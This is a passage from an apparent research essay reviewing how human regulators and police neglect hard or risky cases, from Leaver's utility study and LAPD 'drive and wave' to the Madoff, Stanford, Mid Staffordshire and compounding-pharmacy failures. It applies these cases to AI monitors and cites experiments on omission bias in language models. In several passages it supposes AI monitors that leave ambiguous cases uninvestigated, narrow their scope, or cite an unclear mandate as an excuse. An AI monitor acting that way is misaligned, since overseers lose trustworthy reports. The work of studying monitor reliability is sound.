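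The data covered 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When commissioners' terms were six years instead of five, the chance that a company faced a new review in a given year was about 6 percentage points higher on average. The difference was about 12 points for companies whose costs had recently fallen the most, and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. The increase in reviews under longer terms was therefore largest in the situation where a company would most dislike one.

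Five states also changed their terms, including Pennsylvania, which cut its terms from ten years to five in 1986. In those five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, while in states that kept long terms it fell from 57% to 24%. The extra fall is large, but it comes from only five states and is statistically weak.

Each additional year in term length was also associated with slightly lower electricity prices, a difference Leaver valued at about $20 per household per year. This estimate looks too high because it assumes that a household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the American average. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be just under $7.

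The main weakness of Leaver's study is that the records often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, so Leaver had to count them all. If companies had asked for the extra reviews to raise their income, prices should have been higher under long terms, but they were lower. Commissioners who serve longer may also hold more reviews because they get better at running them. But reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before the sitting commissioners could have lost any experience. Leaver did not follow individual commissioners, though, and could not rule out this explanation.

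Leaver had to infer the motive, but Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked about it directly. For *C. Y. A.*, they surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but picks another for self-protection. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of the ten were defensive. The managers believed they knew of a better option, so inability doesn't explain these decisions.

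Many managers made defensive decisions for reasons other than fear of being wrong. Of the examples they described, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague who seemed likely to harm the team, because moving that person would have meant a confrontation. Parts of the team's service then stalled for 16 months. The figure of one decision in four therefore probably overstates how common it is for an overseer to leave an ambiguous file closed for fear of a wrong finding.

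Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team responded to failure by looking for causes rather than culprits. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and does not show that a culture of blame caused the decisions. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy and some may have withheld it for fear of what their subordinates would report. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive choices increased when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but the choices had no real consequences.

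### Police who withdrew and police who did not

Police officers decide many times a day whether to investigate something. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied what happened when the Los Angeles Police Department made its officers much easier to punish and later reversed the change.

In the late 1990s, it emerged that members of a Los Angeles Police Department anti-gang squad in the city's Rampart area had committed serious crimes, including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. From 1998, the department investigated every complaint from the public. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department had been removing about 13 officers a year for misconduct, and in 1998 it dismissed 60. Officers could not get a promotion or a transfer while a complaint against them was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months.

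Officers responded by driving past instead of stopping, which they called "drive and wave". Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. By then the complaints system had a huge backlog, and in November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they thought frivolous. Investigators upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 1,325 in the first half of 2003. By 2006, arrests per crime had returned to their 1998 level.

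The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department polices neighbouring areas and did not change its rules. Its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4% after 1998, and nine of its stations that lie in the middle of LAPD territory showed no similar swing. A general change in Los Angeles crime is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. But the 40% figure makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. When Prendergast compared individual stations and looked only at serious crimes, the initial fall was between 12% and 26%, depending on the method.

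The recovery after 2002 is more convincing evidence than the earlier decline, because public anger about the scandal might have affected policing in 1998. An administrative backlog prompted the 2002 change, and the department did not publicise it.

Prendergast's explanation is similar to Leaver's. A suspect can complain about rough treatment, but a burglary victim rarely knows whether an officer made a proper effort to find the burglar. Of the 71 complaints for neglect of duty that investigators upheld in the first quarter of 2005, only 9 concerned a failure to investigate properly. Many officers told an independent panel that the way to stay out of trouble was to answer radio calls and do nothing more. A radio call is an assigned task, and neglecting it would show up in the records, while noticing a drug deal and driving on would not.

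Arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67, the largest fall for any serious crime, but this may not mean that the police also withdrew from the most dangerous cases. Homicides rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002. If the two figures cover the same years, the number of homicide arrests fell by only about 8%, and most of the drop in the ratio came from the increase in homicides. Prendergast thinks the withdrawal probably contributed to that increase, but notes that homicides had been falling faster in LAPD areas than in the sheriff's areas before 1998.

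Some of the police work that officers stopped doing under the strict complaints system was harmful. After the department relaxed the system, officers used force about 35% more often relative to serious crime. The strict system may have protected some people from police violence while leaving crimes against others unsolved.

Ba and Rivera (2019) found in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* that closer scrutiny did not make Chicago officers cut back on policing. They argue that most research on police oversight starts with a scandal, which changes the public's behavior as well as officers', so they looked for times when officers had more reason to fear complaints but the public had barely noticed the change. After the police union sent members memos about complaints, serious complaints fell, with no change in crime or officers' effort. After a major scandal,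 complaints and crime both rose. Rivera's later version in *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023) traces the less publicized increases in scrutiny to two unexpected court rulings and reports that officers made fewer stops and used less force after the scandal.

Public outrage can't fully explain the difference between the two cities, because Los Angeles arrests recovered after a change that the public didn't know about. The size of the penalty may partly explain it, since a warning from a union is much milder than a rule under which any complaint can freeze a career for months.

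Another possible reason is that careful work did not protect officers in Los Angeles. Many believed that gang members were coordinating false complaints, and in a 1999 survey 80% said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. Closer scrutiny encourages officers to behave well if doing so prevents complaints, but if complaints arrive regardless, officers can protect themselves only by dealing with fewer people. Chicago officers may have had more control over their complaint records, although neither study tested this directly.

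Several other studies found that oversight did not make officers withdraw from their work. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach (listed in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*) found that Chicago officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld an allegation against them, and showed no sign of disengaging from policing. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations reduced neither officers' effort nor their use of force. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) found that Chicago officers made more arrests if a complaint against them went to a supervisor who opened more investigations, but that this effect reversed after a scandal.

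Withdrawal may do little damage if the abandoned work had little value. Seattle officers made far fewer stops after a federal investigation began in 2011, but Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety*, found no detectable effect on public safety. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, found that officers made fewer arrests that ended without a conviction when complaint records became public. Officers with little recorded misconduct responded most, and those with a lot responded least. The more careful officers gave up arrests that had mostly failed anyway, but if a penalty also discouraged useful investigations, the same pattern would mean that the best investigators held back the most.

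### Complex cases and dangerous cases

The police studies measure how much officers did but contain little information about how hard the cases were. American tax audits are better evidence on complexity. A partnership pays no income tax itself but passes its profits to its partners, which may themselves be partnerships. An auditor may have to trace income through many layers to find out who owes the tax.

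*Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of large partnerships, defined as those with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. The number of these partnerships grew almost sevenfold between 2002 and 2019, to more than 20,000, but the IRS had audited fewer than 0.5% of them in each tax year since 2007. More than 80% of the audits for 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the tax return, over twice the rate for large corporations. At these rates, the IRS would audit fewer than 100 of 20,000 partnerships a year and change fewer than 20 of their returns.

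This looks like an overseer avoiding its hardest cases, and some auditors may have closed cases early to avoid a dispute they could lose. Staff may also have lacked the skill or time to do the work. IRS auditors told the accountability office for an earlier report, *Large Partnerships* (2014), that it could take months just to identify the partner who represented the business. Auditors who can't trace the money will tend to find nothing. Managers may then reasonably send staff to audit corporations instead, even if no one is trying to protect themselves. The IRS may also have picked the wrong partnerships to audit, or many of those it picked may have paid what they owed.

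The audit figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Assigning similar partnerships to specialists and to ordinary auditors would help. If the specialists found far more unpaid tax, lack of skill would explain much of the no-change rate. If the specialists found plenty of unpaid tax when told to audit partnerships, but picked simpler cases when free to choose, avoidance would be more plausible, although they might be picking the cases that raise the most tax per hour.

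Pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat did not avoid the worst cases. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with the state regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others, and the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

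The researchers then used the results to model how the regulator chose its targets. They estimated that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year at the regulator's discretion, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, which assumes that the regulator was trying to cut pollution as much as possible, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The lower number of extreme polluters in the random inspections is more direct evidence that the regulator chose its targets well.

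This seriously challenges any claim that overseers with discretion generally avoid dangerous cases. But a very dirty plant is not necessarily a hard case, because an inspector can compare a chimney sample with a legal limit, which makes the finding fairly easy to defend. In the worked model, a self-protective overseer also opened easy files once the potential harm was large enough. The Gujarat inspectors' behaviour is therefore consistent with either concern about harm or a desire mainly to avoid blame. A plant with ambiguous readings and a potentially catastrophic leak would be a better test.

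### Agencies with several purposes

After a disaster, politicians often blame an agency's structure. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a spill of several million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency responsible for safety on the rig, the Minerals Management Service, also promoted energy development and collected revenue from oil companies. The government decided to split these jobs among three agencies.

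*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) tested the belief behind such reforms, that regulators do worse when they also have other duties. It used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The data covered 1,062 programmes at 144 agencies, according to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book. Regulators with other major duties scored 32% lower on average than other regulators, and 17% lower than agencies that did no regulating.

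This seems to favour narrow mandates, but the scores came from the executive branch grading its own programmes, and Carrigan used them to measure how well agencies met their goals. An agency could meet all its goals while ignoring a hazard that none of them covered. Narrowing a mandate could therefore raise an agency's score by removing its most difficult problem from its goals, even if nobody else took that problem on.

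The comparison also can't show what would happen if the government split up a particular agency. Carrigan concluded that keeping duties together can be better, because jobs with conflicting goals may still need close coordination. Defenders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made a similar argument in 2010, saying that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy.

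An agency's priorities also depend on what politicians want from it. Congress almost abolished the Minerals Management Service in the 1990s and later valued it for the money it raised. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same Congress.

Having several purposes is also different from watching for many kinds of harm. A monitor that looks for 20 types of misconduct has a broad mandate but only one purpose. The Minerals Management Service is more like an AI system that has to help an agent finish its work quickly and also report the agent's misconduct. Carrigan's results are a reason to be wary of that arrangement, but an operator can't use them to decide how many types of harm one monitor should look for.

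### Careers, fatigue and pay

Human overseers sometimes investigate less when they can be criticized for investigating but not for doing nothing. The Los Angeles study is the strongest evidence for this, and Leaver's results also support it. The Chicago studies show that closer scrutiny does not always have this effect. None of the research establishes that overseers avoid cases that are both hard and dangerous. Leaver studied overcharging, the partnership audits may reflect a lack of skill rather than avoidance, and the Gujarat inspectors targeted the dirtiest plants.

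Leaver's test depends on career concerns, because a longer term matters only to someone who will need another job. An AI monitor has no next employer, but one-sided complaints could still shape its behavior if a company keeps dropping the monitors that raise the most false alarms.

Los Angeles officers feared losing promotions and jobs, which a monitor can't lose in the same sense. The possible lesson about careful work applies more easily to monitors. If a grader's marks on hard cases are close to random, thorough investigations earn penalties nearly as often as sloppy ones. Training then gives the monitor little reason to investigate more carefully, but may still give it a reason to investigate less.

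The German survey applies less well to AI monitors. Its most common examples involved awkward relations with colleagues, and a monitor doesn't have to work alongside the people whose agent it reports. Pressure from superiors is more relevant, since developers train language models to follow instructions.

None of these studies isolated the effect of fatigue, but time and expertise probably mattered a great deal in the partnership audits. An AI monitor doesn't get tired of following income through 15 layers of ownership, but it might lack the skill, or its operator might not want to pay for the computing time.

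It is hard to pay police officers by results. Prendergast calculates that a Los Angeles street officer arrests only five or six people a year for serious crimes, too few to judge the officer's work by statistics. An operator can run an AI monitor on thousands of test cases in a day, so the operator can find out what the monitor fails to investigate much more easily than a police chief can with an officer.

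Human overseers differ. In Leaver's model, able commissioners open reviews that weaker ones avoid, so a case that one official would neglect may reach another who pursues it. But a company may run thousands of copies of a single AI model with the same instructions. If one copy tends to leave a certain kind of case closed, the others probably will too.

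## Inquiries into dangers that no regulator pursued

Statistical studies of overseers cover thousands of decisions but rarely record how dangerous a neglected case was. An official inquiry examines one disaster, so the danger is not in doubt, and investigators can often read officials' emails and question them under oath about why they did not pursue it.

In three well-documented cases, involving a financial fraud, a hospital and a pharmacy, regulators received warnings for years before the disaster became public. Of the five explanations for why an AI monitor might leave a case unaddressed, all but refusal also apply to human regulators: a gap in the mandate, inability, self-protective avoidance, and failure to act on an alarm.

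### Madoff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme. He told clients that he was investing their money in shares and options, but he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the fraud had reached $50 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had clear authority to investigate him.

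H. David Kotz, the inspector general (internal watchdog) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained to the Senate why the agency had not caught Bernard Madoff (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). His team had searched about 3.7 million emails and taken evidence from 122 people. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. One of them, submitted in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005, eventually listed about 30 reasons for suspicion under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". The SEC responded to the complaints with three examinations of Madoff's business and two investigations, but its staff never checked with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

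In 1992, examiners looked at records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers, but they got the records from Madoff. In 2004 and 2005, the Washington and New York offices examined him at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of the teams. Both teams looked mainly for front-running, which is trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. A supervisor explained this focus by saying "that was the area of expertise for my crew", according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Cooley.

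The SEC's mandate covered Ponzi schemes, but the examiners chose a narrower scope for their inquiry. An AI triage agent that chooses what to look for in a flagged transcript could do the same, and its operator would see a completed investigation in the logs.

For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts compared Madoff's paperwork with independent records, a check the SEC's examiners had skipped. The paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. The Depository Trust Company's records showed his whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, almost 400 times fewer. The SEC's Washington team had drafted a letter asking another body for similar trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to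 review.

Madoff's fraud was dangerous but not hard to uncover, since a thorough investigation would almost certainly have found it. But the experts already knew about the fraud and understood how brokers settle trades, so their result doesn't show that the original examiners could have done the same work.

Most of the evidence suggests that the teams were unable rather than unwilling to find the fraud. They were inexperienced and did not understand how Madoff's firm settled its trades. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators many staff "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme". Some staff asked for the decisive evidence but failed to recognise it. A financial institution told an assistant director that Madoff's account had no activity in the period in question, and enforcement staff learned that he held no options on a date they had asked about. Nobody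 followed up on either answer. Officials who wanted to avoid finding a fraud would have had little reason to ask these questions.

The one clear sign of self-protection dates from June 2005, when the New York examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds, which collected money from investors and passed it to Madoff. Their supervisor told them not to, apparently in part for fear of a lawsuit. One examiner believed the supervisor was worried about liability if the funds withdrew their money. Unlike the overseer in the worked model, who risked a penalty for a wrong finding, this supervisor apparently feared a penalty just for asking questions.

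However, that fear can't explain much of the SEC's failure. Writing to the Depository Trust Company would not have alarmed any investors, and the examiners didn't do that either. Competing work also contributed, as the Washington team moved to a higher-priority project on mutual funds and never returned to Madoff.

The incomplete examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them. In the worked model, society loses the same amount whether an overseer leaves a harmful file closed or opens it and wrongly clears the suspect. Madoff's case suggests that a wrong clearance can be worse, because other people may stop looking.

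### A fraud that examiners recognised

The SEC's handling of another financier, Robert Allen Stanford, is closer to the avoidance that might affect AI monitors. Kotz (2010), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, described how examiners in the agency's Fort Worth office became suspicious of Stanford in 1997. He was selling certificates of deposit, a savings product, with returns that looked too high for the safe investments supposedly behind them. After six days of field work, the examiners concluded that the sales material appeared to misrepresent the product, and they recorded a possible Ponzi scheme in the SEC's database.

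They examined Stanford's business again in 1998, 2002 and 2004 and reached much the same conclusion each time, while the suspected fraud grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion. After each examination they tried to persuade the office's enforcement group, which could bring legal action, to investigate. The group opened an inquiry in 1998 but closed it after three months, when a voluntary request for documents produced no evidence of fraud. It made no other serious effort until late 2005, after a change of leadership. The SEC finally sued Stanford in 2009 over an alleged $8 billion scheme.

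Kotz found that senior officials in Fort Worth believed headquarters judged them on how many cases they brought. These officials told their staff that novel or complex cases were unwelcome. One manager said the group had not pursued an insider's complaint in 2003 because it might have spent many resources on a case it could not bring. The group also forwarded a 2002 complaint to the Texas securities regulator instead of answering it.

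This is the crowding-out problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. The examiners had the ability and raised the alarm, so the failure came later. The group was partly protecting itself, since a long investigation that ended without a case would have hurt its numbers. But reducing the penalty for a failed investigation would not have been enough, because even a successful Stanford case would have taken as much time as several easy ones.

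There may also have been another motive. A former head of the enforcement group had helped block several investigations of Stanford. After leaving the SEC, he asked three times for permission to represent Stanford, and did so briefly in 2006. Kotz did not find that an improper relationship caused the group's reluctance.

### Mid Staffordshire hospital

Poor care at Stafford Hospital in England may have caused hundreds of deaths between 2005 and 2009, according to SHP's *More resource to help HSE prosecute serious health-care failings* (2013). Two regulators each had part of what they needed to deal with it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, could prosecute employers who endangered the public, including patients. The Healthcare Commission, and from 2009 its successor the Care Quality Commission, regulated the quality of care but could not prosecute a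 hospital for this kind of harm.

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by Robert Francis, concluded that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had been "unable or unwilling" to prosecute. The law allowed the HSE to act in hospitals, but its policy gave low priority to cases involving doctors' clinical judgement because it thought other regulators were better placed to assess them. It continued to deal with falls, scalds and electrical faults.

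Clive Brookes, the HSE's principal inspector for the area, told the inquiry that the policy, as he understood it, was for the HSE to deal with physical problems with a hospital or its equipment, but to "leave it to somebody else" when the problem was the behaviour of doctors and nurses. Brookes had not known that the Healthcare Commission lacked the power to prosecute.

Limited resources partly explain the policy. Brookes's team had five to nine inspectors for most of Staffordshire, and hospitals were a small part of their work. The local office could receive about 70 reports of accidents and illness a week, but under the reporting rules few of them involved harm to patients. The computer model that ranked sites by risk never ranked the hospital high enough to trigger an inspection in those years.

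The HSE's later guidance on which incidents to investigate shows how a rule can exclude hard cases without mentioning them. For deaths that employers didn't have to report, inspectors could make initial enquiries, but they could investigate fully only if the case met four conditions. The incident had to have caused death or injuries serious enough to kill, the industry had to have a known safety standard, usable evidence had to be likely, and someone had to have already established a clear and likely link between a breach of the standard and the harm. A full investigation is often the only way to establish that link. An AI monitor told to investigate only well-supported suspicions would leave ambiguous cases alone for the same reason, even if it faced no penalty for mistakes.

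The HSE may also have worried that if it opened one case, people would expect it to open all the similar ones. Gillian Astbury, a 66-year-old diabetic, died at the hospital in 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin. HSJ, a health service magazine, reported evidence to the inquiry that the HSE was reluctant to prosecute because it could not cope with more families coming forward.

The Healthcare Commission did more than the HSE. It eventually investigated the hospital and published a highly critical report in 2009, so the gap was more in prosecution than in investigation. The regional health authority, which was supposed to hold the hospital to account, did less. When statistics showed high death rates, it questioned how staff had coded the records. Francis found that it saw its job as defending the hospital against the Healthcare Commission. A fear of making mistakes would not explain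 this loyalty to the organisation under review.

The evidence therefore mainly supports a mandate gap, though the HSE's own policy had helped create it. After the inquiry, the government promised the HSE enough money to use its powers in hospitals. The HSE then prosecuted the hospital's managing trust over Astbury's death, alleging that it had failed to run proper systems for handovers and record-keeping, according to Local Government Lawyer. *Mind the gap* (Beattie, 2013) reports that the trust pleaded guilty in October 2013. The HSE brought the case under a 1974 law, so it had had the necessary power all along.

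Since April 2015, the Care Quality Commission has been able to prosecute care providers itself when unsafe treatment causes avoidable harm. This gave one organisation both the power to prosecute and the responsibility for clinical care, but did not guarantee good oversight. Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 2)* quotes the MP Karin Smyth as saying in January 2025 that many people running council care services had little confidence in the commission's performance.

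### The New England Compounding Center

A compounding pharmacy mixes drugs to order, for example by turning a tablet into a liquid for a child who can't swallow it. In the United States, state boards license pharmacies, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturers. Massachusetts required compounders to have a prescription for each patient, but the New England Compounding Center shipped drugs in bulk, which made it look more like a manufacturer.

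In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis. By the time the House Energy and Commerce Committee published *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, 53 people had died. The Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012) traces warnings about the company back to the year after it opened.

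| Date | Warning | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The company sent doctors blank prescription forms, which broke state rules | The state board sent a private warning letter |
| 2002 | Patients fell ill after steroid injections, and the FDA found bacteria in 5 of 16 vials | The FDA inspected the company, then left action to the state board |
| 2004 | The board's staff recommended a public reprimand | The board proposed public censure and probation, but agreed a private settlement in 2006 |
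| 2006 | An outside auditor found holes in four of eight gloves that staff wore while preparing drugs | The company made changes, and the board closed the matter in June |
| 2006 | The FDA objected to large-scale production and sales without individual prescriptions | It threatened to seize products, repeated the warning in 2008 and took no further action |
| 2012 | Colorado's pharmacy board sent Massachusetts photographic evidence of illegal shipments | The Massachusetts board's staff did nothing |

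Regulators could have acted in most of these cases. FDA inspectors concluded in 2003 that the company had problems with the sterility of its injectable steroids. They recommended that Massachusetts stop it from manufacturing until it could show that it made its products reliably, and that the FDA seek a court order if the state was unwilling. But the FDA does not appear to have checked what the state did, so it had no way of knowing whether it needed to seek the order.

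The board's outside auditor was also a poor safeguard. It reported in April 2006 that the company largely complied with the standards. Six days later, a jury convicted two of the auditor's executives of fraud in another case.

Most of the evidence suggests that people received a warning and failed to act. OpenAI's staff did this once, before the Hugging Face break-in, while the pharmacy's regulators did it repeatedly over 13 years. House Republican staff found that the FDA had considered further inspections and enforcement after 2006 but "repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled" them (American Medical News, 2013). The Senate HELP Committee staff blamed "bureaucratic inertia", which describes the delays but does not explain them.

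Divided authority gave each regulator a reason to wait for the other, as in Buzbee's regulatory commons. The Associated Press (2012) described compounding as a legal gray area between state and federal law. In April 2002, the Supreme Court struck down advertising restrictions in the section of federal law on compounding. A lower court had ruled that the rest of the section was invalid without them, so it was unclear which provisions the FDA could still use. At a meeting with the state board in February 2003, officials decided that the findings suggested the company was a compounder rather than a manufacturer. The FDA said it would generally defer to the states on pharmacies.

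The evidence that the state board gave way to pressure is weaker. The company's lawyer warned that a public reprimand would set off inquiries in other states, with "devastating" costs. The board rejected this argument in November 2004, but over the next year state lawyers negotiated a settlement that kept the matter private. As with Leaver's utility companies, the complaints came from one side only, because patients could not lobby the board about contaminated injections they would not receive until 2012.

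Congress passed a law in 2013 to clarify who regulates compounding. The law restored the disputed section without the advertising restrictions and created a category of bulk compounders that register with the FDA and accept its inspections. At a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing on the law, one member was still troubled by "what seemed to be missed opportunities" to prevent the outbreak.

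### When an unclear mandate is an excuse

An unclear mandate causes neglect if the overseer would have acted had it known the case was its responsibility. It is an excuse if the overseer has another reason to avoid the case and the unclear mandate lets it do so without criticism. Both can be true at once, since a lawyer at the FDA could sincerely doubt the agency's authority and also be glad not to have to defend it in court.

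When an overseer claims authority at some times and disclaims it at others, that suggests the disclaimer is an excuse. In May 2002, a month after the Supreme Court's decision, the FDA issued guidance reasserting its right to inspect compounding pharmacies. Nine months later it deferred to Massachusetts. In 2006 and 2008 the FDA told the company that it could seize the company's products, but it never did. Legal doubt can't fully explain this, because nobody disputed the FDA's general authority over adulterated drugs.

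The political scientist Moshe Maor argued in *Organizational Reputation and Jurisdictional Claims* (2010) that the FDA's concern for its reputation helps explain when it claims jurisdiction and when it holds back. An agency with that concern might well assert its authority in letters, which take little effort, but avoid a court case that it could lose in public. The compounding records fit this explanation, but they also fit a busy agency that thought the state would handle the problem.

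A better test is whether the overseer acts once the uncertainty is removed. At Mid Staffordshire, the inquiry concluded that Brookes would have made the same decisions even if he had known that the Healthcare Commission could not prosecute, so his failure to investigate was not due to confusion about the Commission's powers. The HSE's prosecution in 2013 also suggests that it could have acted earlier. But by then it had been promised more money and had faced heavy public criticism, so the prosecution doesn't show whether it had been short of resources or had wanted to avoid difficult cases.

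Some regulators may benefit from not knowing about a danger. *On the will to ignorance in bureaucracy* (McGoey, 2007) draws on interviews with psychiatrists and health analysts about the British dispute over the safety of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It describes a "will to ignorance" in regulatory bureaucracies that made them less able to do their stated job. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) develops the idea that ignorance can be an asset. For instance, officials can more easily defend their failure to warn the public earlier if the evidence of harm stays uncertain.

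Deliberate ignorance would also make it harder to link a missed danger to a case the overseer had closed. For example, an overseer might not request data that could later prove it had reason to worry. This is difficult to test, because an official who never asked for the data may have been avoiding an unwelcome answer or may have seen no reason to ask. People who took part in a bitter public dispute may be too quick to assume the official was avoiding the answer.

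*Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (2009), which McGoey wrote with Emily Jackson, describes how uncertainty about the law protected the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline. The company had withheld trial results showing that its antidepressant Seroxat did not work for childhood depression and increased the risk of suicidal behaviour in children. The British medicines regulator investigated for four and a half years, then announced in 2008 that the company would not face prosecution because the law at the time had not been clear enough. The regulator did pursue this case, but apparently it had not noticed the gaps in the duty to disclose such data, or had not got them fixed, before it needed to rely on that duty.

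An operator can run the same test on an AI monitor by rewriting its instructions. Suppose a monitor does not investigate an audit-log request, explaining that audit logs may be another team's responsibility. The operator adds a sentence making audit logs the monitor's responsibility and gives it the same file again. If it now investigates, the unclear mandate was probably the cause. If it declines again for a new reason, such as insufficient evidence, the mandate may have been an excuse, but the operator would still have to check that the monitor can recognise the problem.

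### What inquiries leave out

Governments rarely hold public inquiries into disasters that a regulator prevented, so it is hard to tell which features of a failed investigation caused it to fail. The Madoff examiners followed a narrow plan, but narrow plans may be common in successful examinations too.

An inquiry into a regulator's worst failure covers only one missed fraud, so it can't show whether narrow examination plans make examiners more likely to miss fraud. That requires comparing the frauds they missed with the frauds they caught. Suppose a regulator examined 100 large frauds, caught 50 and missed 50, and that examiners had a narrow plan in 40 of the cases they missed. If they also had a narrow plan in 40 of the cases they caught, there is no sign that the plan made a difference. If they had one in only 15 of the cases they caught, examiners with narrow plans missed 40 of 55 frauds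 (73%), while those with broad plans missed 10 of 45 (22%).

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Kotz's team already knew that Madoff was guilty when it searched for emails containing his name. The SEC's staff had to pick him out from the hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals the agency receives each year. Many of those must have concerned honest firms, and some of those accusations were probably also detailed and confident.

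Some evidence suggests that Madoff looked suspicious at the time. Kotz found that numerous private firms had seen the same warning signs and decided it would be unwise to invest with him, although they had no power to demand his records. But their decision was easier than the SEC's, because a firm that wrongly suspects a broker only has to put its money elsewhere, while a regulator needs proof to take a broker to court.

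Motives are harder still to establish. People give evidence to an inquiry after a disaster, when their jobs and reputations may depend on their answers. An official may rather admit to inexperience or overwork than to fear, and an inquiry that finds an investigation was badly planned may have little reason to look for a further cause. The New York office's fear of a lawsuit became known because the examiners described what their supervisor had told them. If the supervisor had assigned them other work without explaining why, investigators would probably have blamed the missing visits on poor planning.

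A proper comparison would start with warnings rather than disasters. Researchers would take a large sample of complaints to a regulator, including some about dangers it caught, some about dangers it missed and some about firms that had done nothing wrong. They would remove the names and any information learned later. Experts who did not know the outcomes would then rate how serious each danger would be if it were real, and how hard it would be to investigate. If the regulator had investigated a smaller share of the hard cases than of equally serious easy ones, that would be evidence that it neglected hard cases. To show that officials were protecting themselves, the researchers would also need to compare regulators or periods with different penalties for officials' mistakes.

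The inquiries contain a few small comparisons of this kind. Fort Worth's examiners and its enforcement group had access to the same evidence about Stanford, but only the examiners pressed for action. Their jobs differed in more than their rewards, though, since examiners could report a suspicion while enforcement staff had to build a legal case. Colorado ordered the New England Compounding Center to stop its illegal shipments in 2011, while Massachusetts let it keep operating. Colorado was acting against a distant supplier, whereas Massachusetts would have had to act against a local business whose lawyers had already fought its pharmacy board once. This fits the theory that overseers avoid cases likely to cause them trouble, but the Massachusetts board was also disorganised. According to the Senate HELP Committee, it appeared to have no working system for logging complaints, and Colorado's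 2012 warning turned up months later in the email of the board's executive director.

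## Experiments on language models as overseers

Experiments on language models can vary an overseer's penalty while keeping the case the same, which no inquiry could do. But the closest experiments so far have studied parts of avoidance separately, such as a preference for inaction or a tendency to leave shared problems to others. None of them penalizes a monitor for wrong findings and then offers it hard cases.

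### A preference for doing nothing

People often judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine with a small risk of serious side effects, even though the disease carries a larger risk of the same harm. An overseer with this bias could leave a hard file closed even if it faced no penalty, because opening the file is an action.

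Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) that language models had a stronger omission bias than people. Lee, Song and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action* (2026). They point out that the earlier experiment used only 13 pairs of questions and a few model families, and didn't test any way to reduce the bias.

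Each pair describes one dilemma twice. In one example, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill the deer humanely is with the driver, and the question is whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that favours killing the deer will answer yes and then no, and one that favours sparing it will answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it is consistent only in choosing to do nothing.

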